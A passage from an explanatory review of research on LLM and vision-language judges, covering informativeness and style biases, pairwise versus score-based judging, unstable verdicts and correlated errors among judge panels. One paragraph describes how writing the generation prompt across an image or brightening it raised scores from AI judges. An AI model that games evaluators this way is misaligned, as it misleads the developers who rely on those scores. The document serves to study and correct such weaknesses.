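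*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that comparison data alone can't separate quality from a judge's preference for a style of presentation. If a judge keeps choosing the more vivid image, that image may be better or the judge may be biased towards vivid colours, and the votes look the same either way. To find out which, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or a test that changes only the colours. The answer can also differ between judges. Among the paper's fifteen text judges, the cheap ones strongly favoured wordy answers and the frontier ones did not.

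### Informative answers that contradict the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear visual example of a stable error. The judges saw an image, a question about it and two written answers. In one case, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image didn't show the name, while the other gave a name and said it appeared on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show one.

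To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and pick the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. They then computed each judge's accuracy separately for pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer and pairs where people had preferred the less informative one. The judge's informativeness bias is the difference between the two accuracies.

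On pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the other. That is a bias of 59 points, compared with 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap is unlikely to come only from the second group of pairs being harder, because a judge should still be right about half the time on hard pairs. If GPT-4o had a 26.3% chance of being right on each pair in the second group, the majority of three independent votes would be right 17% of the time.

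The benchmark's overall accuracy hides the judges' preference for more informative answers, because the less informative answer was correct on only 32% of pairs. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Removing the image from the original set lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%, so it apparently could reach most of its verdicts without the image.

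Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length doesn't explain the whole effect. GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points on pairs with nearly equal lengths.

Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct the answers before comparing them:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image, fixes the mistakes and removes unsupported claims.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text.
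3. It compares the original answers with this reference and picks the better one.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% where people preferred the less informative answer, and from 85.3% to 90.1% where they preferred the more informative one. A simpler version, in which the judge wrote its own answer without seeing the candidates and used it as the reference, lowered overall accuracy to 65.1%. This version made the judge reject correct details missing from its own answer.

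The gains were smaller for judges with weaker vision, such as LLaVA-1.5-13B, which rose from 56.2% to 59.5%. BIRCH roughly doubled the judging time for the one model that was timed. GPT-4o was still right less than half the time on pairs where the less informative answer was correct, either because it left errors in the reference or because it preferred the more informative answer even when the reference was good. Still, one extra call to check the facts helped far more than repeating the comparison could have.

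Judges can also neglect the image when scoring single answers. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score single answers, then replaced the image with an unrelated one and measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. With reasoning switched on, the share was 0.96 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but only 0.30 for GPT-5.1. When a black square replaced the image, the share was 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.19 for GPT-5.1. Some recent judges are therefore much more sensitive to the image than others, and a developer can run the same test cheaply.

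When the candidates are images, irrelevant changes to them can have a similar effect. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) brightened images, added black borders or wrote text on them, and found that such changes could raise the scores from all eight judges they tested. Writing the generation prompt across the picture raised scores most consistently, so image D might gain from carrying the words "a black cat asleep in the basket of a red bicycle". Pairwise comparison was similarly vulnerable. Tests by Vu and colleagues suggested that a judge can also follow a general preference instead of the criterion in the question.

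BIRCH doesn't transfer directly to images, because a judge can't correct a picture the way it can correct a sentence. The closest equivalent may be to have the judge list what each picture contains and where it departs from the prompt before comparing the pictures.

### Superficial differences side by side

Showing two candidates together may draw attention to the wrong features. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a job interview in which the more fluent speaker beats an applicant with better technical skills. Fluency is easy to compare and can distract from what the job requires.

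The test used two sets of text pairs. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks polished but doesn't follow it. MT-Bench has ordinary answers, with 1,131 human verdicts. Each judge either scored the answers separately or compared them. The table also includes PREPAIR, a proposed remedy in which the judge first reviews each answer in a separate call, then compares the two with both reviews in the prompt.

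| Judge | LLMBar: scores | LLMBar: pairs | LLMBar: PREPAIR | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: pairs | MT-Bench: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Pairwise comparison was less accurate than scoring on the adversarial pairs and more accurate on the ordinary ones. The loss on adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5-turbo but 2 points for GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent in current frontier judges. Some of the reversal may come from a difference in scoring method, which makes the gain on MT-Bench harder to interpret. The judges gave whole-number scores on MT-Bench, and these often tie, whereas on LLMBar Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible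 scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The judges often identified the flaw in the answer they wrongly chose. Jeong and colleagues had a pairwise judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse answer. As with the invented park name, the judge had the relevant information but gave it too little weight.

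PREPAIR provides the best evidence that the side-by-side view contributes to the error. In a control version, the judge wrote the same kind of reviews but saw both answers at once. On LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7% in the control and 78.1% with separate reviews, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 37.6% and 54.2%. GPT-4o showed no difference. Separate reviews require extra calls, but a developer can reuse them, so a round robin of four candidates needs four reviews for its six comparisons.

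Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the effect of superficial features more directly by changing the style of an answer. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each of four open Llama and Qwen judges preferred. A model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or fix mistakes, and the judges compared the pair again.

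The rewritten answer overturned the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. The rates were similar for all three styles and for judges with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. These changes occurred even though Tripathi and colleagues combined the judge's probabilities from both answer orders.

There are two reasons to treat the 35% with caution. First, people might also prefer some of the rewritten answers, since MT-Bench has no rule that tone is irrelevant. Second, scores can look robust because they are coarse. A judge that gives every answer a 6 will never change its preference, but it can't choose a winner either.

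A second experiment partly answers both objections. The task was to follow three formatting instructions, which a program could check, and the worse answer broke one, two or three of them. Before any rewriting, scores and pairwise comparison both identified the better answer, so the scores were sensitive enough to detect the broken instructions. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores stayed about the same.

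List selection probably shares this weakness, because it also shows the candidates together. A list of four may be even worse than a pair, since it gives the judge more to check and is more likely to include a candidate with a striking but irrelevant feature. But splitting the list into pairs offers no obvious protection, because a candidate that wins every pair through such a feature also wins a round robin.

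Neither study tested list selection with rewritten answers. The closest evidence is a smaller experiment in which Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of them. When the replaced answer came last in the prompt, the other two switched order on 10.5% of lists for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When it came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be random, and the experiment doesn't show that superficial features caused them.

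A direct test would be to make one of the worse candidates more assertive, or more vivid if it is an image, and record how often it wins under each format. The results would also show whether separate reviews protect a list judge as well as they protect a pairwise judge.

### Winners between equals

A pairwise question usually produces a winner even when the candidates are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* examines this with 29 text tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small, older models. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the order chosen at random, and scored every answer 50 times.

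On average, 13.6% of a judge's votes on a question differed from its most common verdict. The paper calls this a flip rate, although both randomness and the changing order could contribute to it. The instability was concentrated in about half of the questions, where 23.6% of votes differed from the most common verdict, compared with 2.9% in the rest. The average gap between the two answers' scores was just 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

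The paper concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences that barely exist, but the scores are weak evidence for this. The significance test pools all 29 questions, so it could miss differences that favour one model on some questions and the other on the rest. Repeated scores of the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.36 between two averages of 50 scores is about three standard errors.

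Pairwise verdicts can be informative even when the judge's scores are close or tied. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's direct comparisons were usually right on pairs its own scores had tied. Its accuracy on those pairs was 66.3% when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

A developer can try to expose arbitrary winners by allowing ties or repeating the question, but allowing ties may not help much. Tripathi and colleagues offered a tie option on pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. Their judges called a tie on only 2% to 7% of these pairs, whereas when the answers were scored separately, the scores were equal on 85% to 93%. The image judge in *GenArena* instead called too many ties, so a developer has to check how each judge uses the option.

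Repeated votes reveal a judge that is undecided, though a few are not enough. If two images are equal and the judge picks between them at random, all three votes agree 25% of the time, and all five agree 6% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, one vote matched the verdict of all 50 votes 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 votes to reach even 90%.

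A temperature of 0 lowered the average share of votes that differed from the usual verdict to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It can also hide uncertainty, because a judge that barely prefers one answer will then choose it nearly every time. Repeated votes on a single prompt also don't show how its wording affects the verdict. In the paper, a differently worded prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 votes.

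### Votes that share errors

A developer might ask several different judges instead of repeating the question to one, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The benefit depends on how often they make the same ones. A common summary is the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel counts as n votes when the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and as one vote when the judges always err together (ρ = 1).

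Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten text judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Their ten votes were therefore worth about 3.5 independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Five of those models were worth only 1.96 independent votes, and all nine were worth 2.18. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature made almost no difference. On a separate set of pairwise comparisons, the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes.

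Five judges with correlated errors can be worth less than two equally accurate judges with independent errors. Suppose each of the five is right 80% of the time. On 40% of questions they all give one shared answer, as if a single judge had voted for them all, and on the rest they answer independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.4, close to the one Kohli measured, and the formula gives 5 / 2.6 = 1.9 effective votes.

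| | Two independent judges | Five correlated judges |
|---|---|---|
| All are right | 64% | 52% |
| All are wrong | 4% | 8% |
| Chance that a unanimous verdict is right | 94% | 87% |
| Chance that the majority is right (coin toss for ties) | 80% | 89% |

A unanimous verdict from the five correlated judges is less trustworthy than one from the two independent judges. The five still choose correctly more often overall, because neither judge in a pair can outvote the other's mistake. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the effective number of votes doesn't predict a panel's accuracy. It measures how much evidence the votes provide, but accuracy also depends on which judges err together and on which questions.

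Unanimous mistakes are common. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. On the pairwise questions, the panel's majority was right less often than its best member (92.7% versus 95.5%), although a developer needs labelled examples to identify that member.

Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge. Wrong labels may explain part of this correlation. Accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label and be marked wrong on the same pair, and such cases make up a larger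 share of errors when judges make few others.

Adding weaker judges can increase independence, but it doesn't always improve the verdict. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes on those pairs, and adding five open models doubled this to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three strongest judges alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three.

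These figures come from judges of text, and the correlation could be higher or lower for judges of images. Repeated votes from a single judge are probably even less independent, since the judges that Huang and colleagues tested on image edits rarely reversed a verdict when run again.

Shared errors can also make a leaderboard look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers on samples of 100 questions, using votes from all ten open judges. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it counted each question once.
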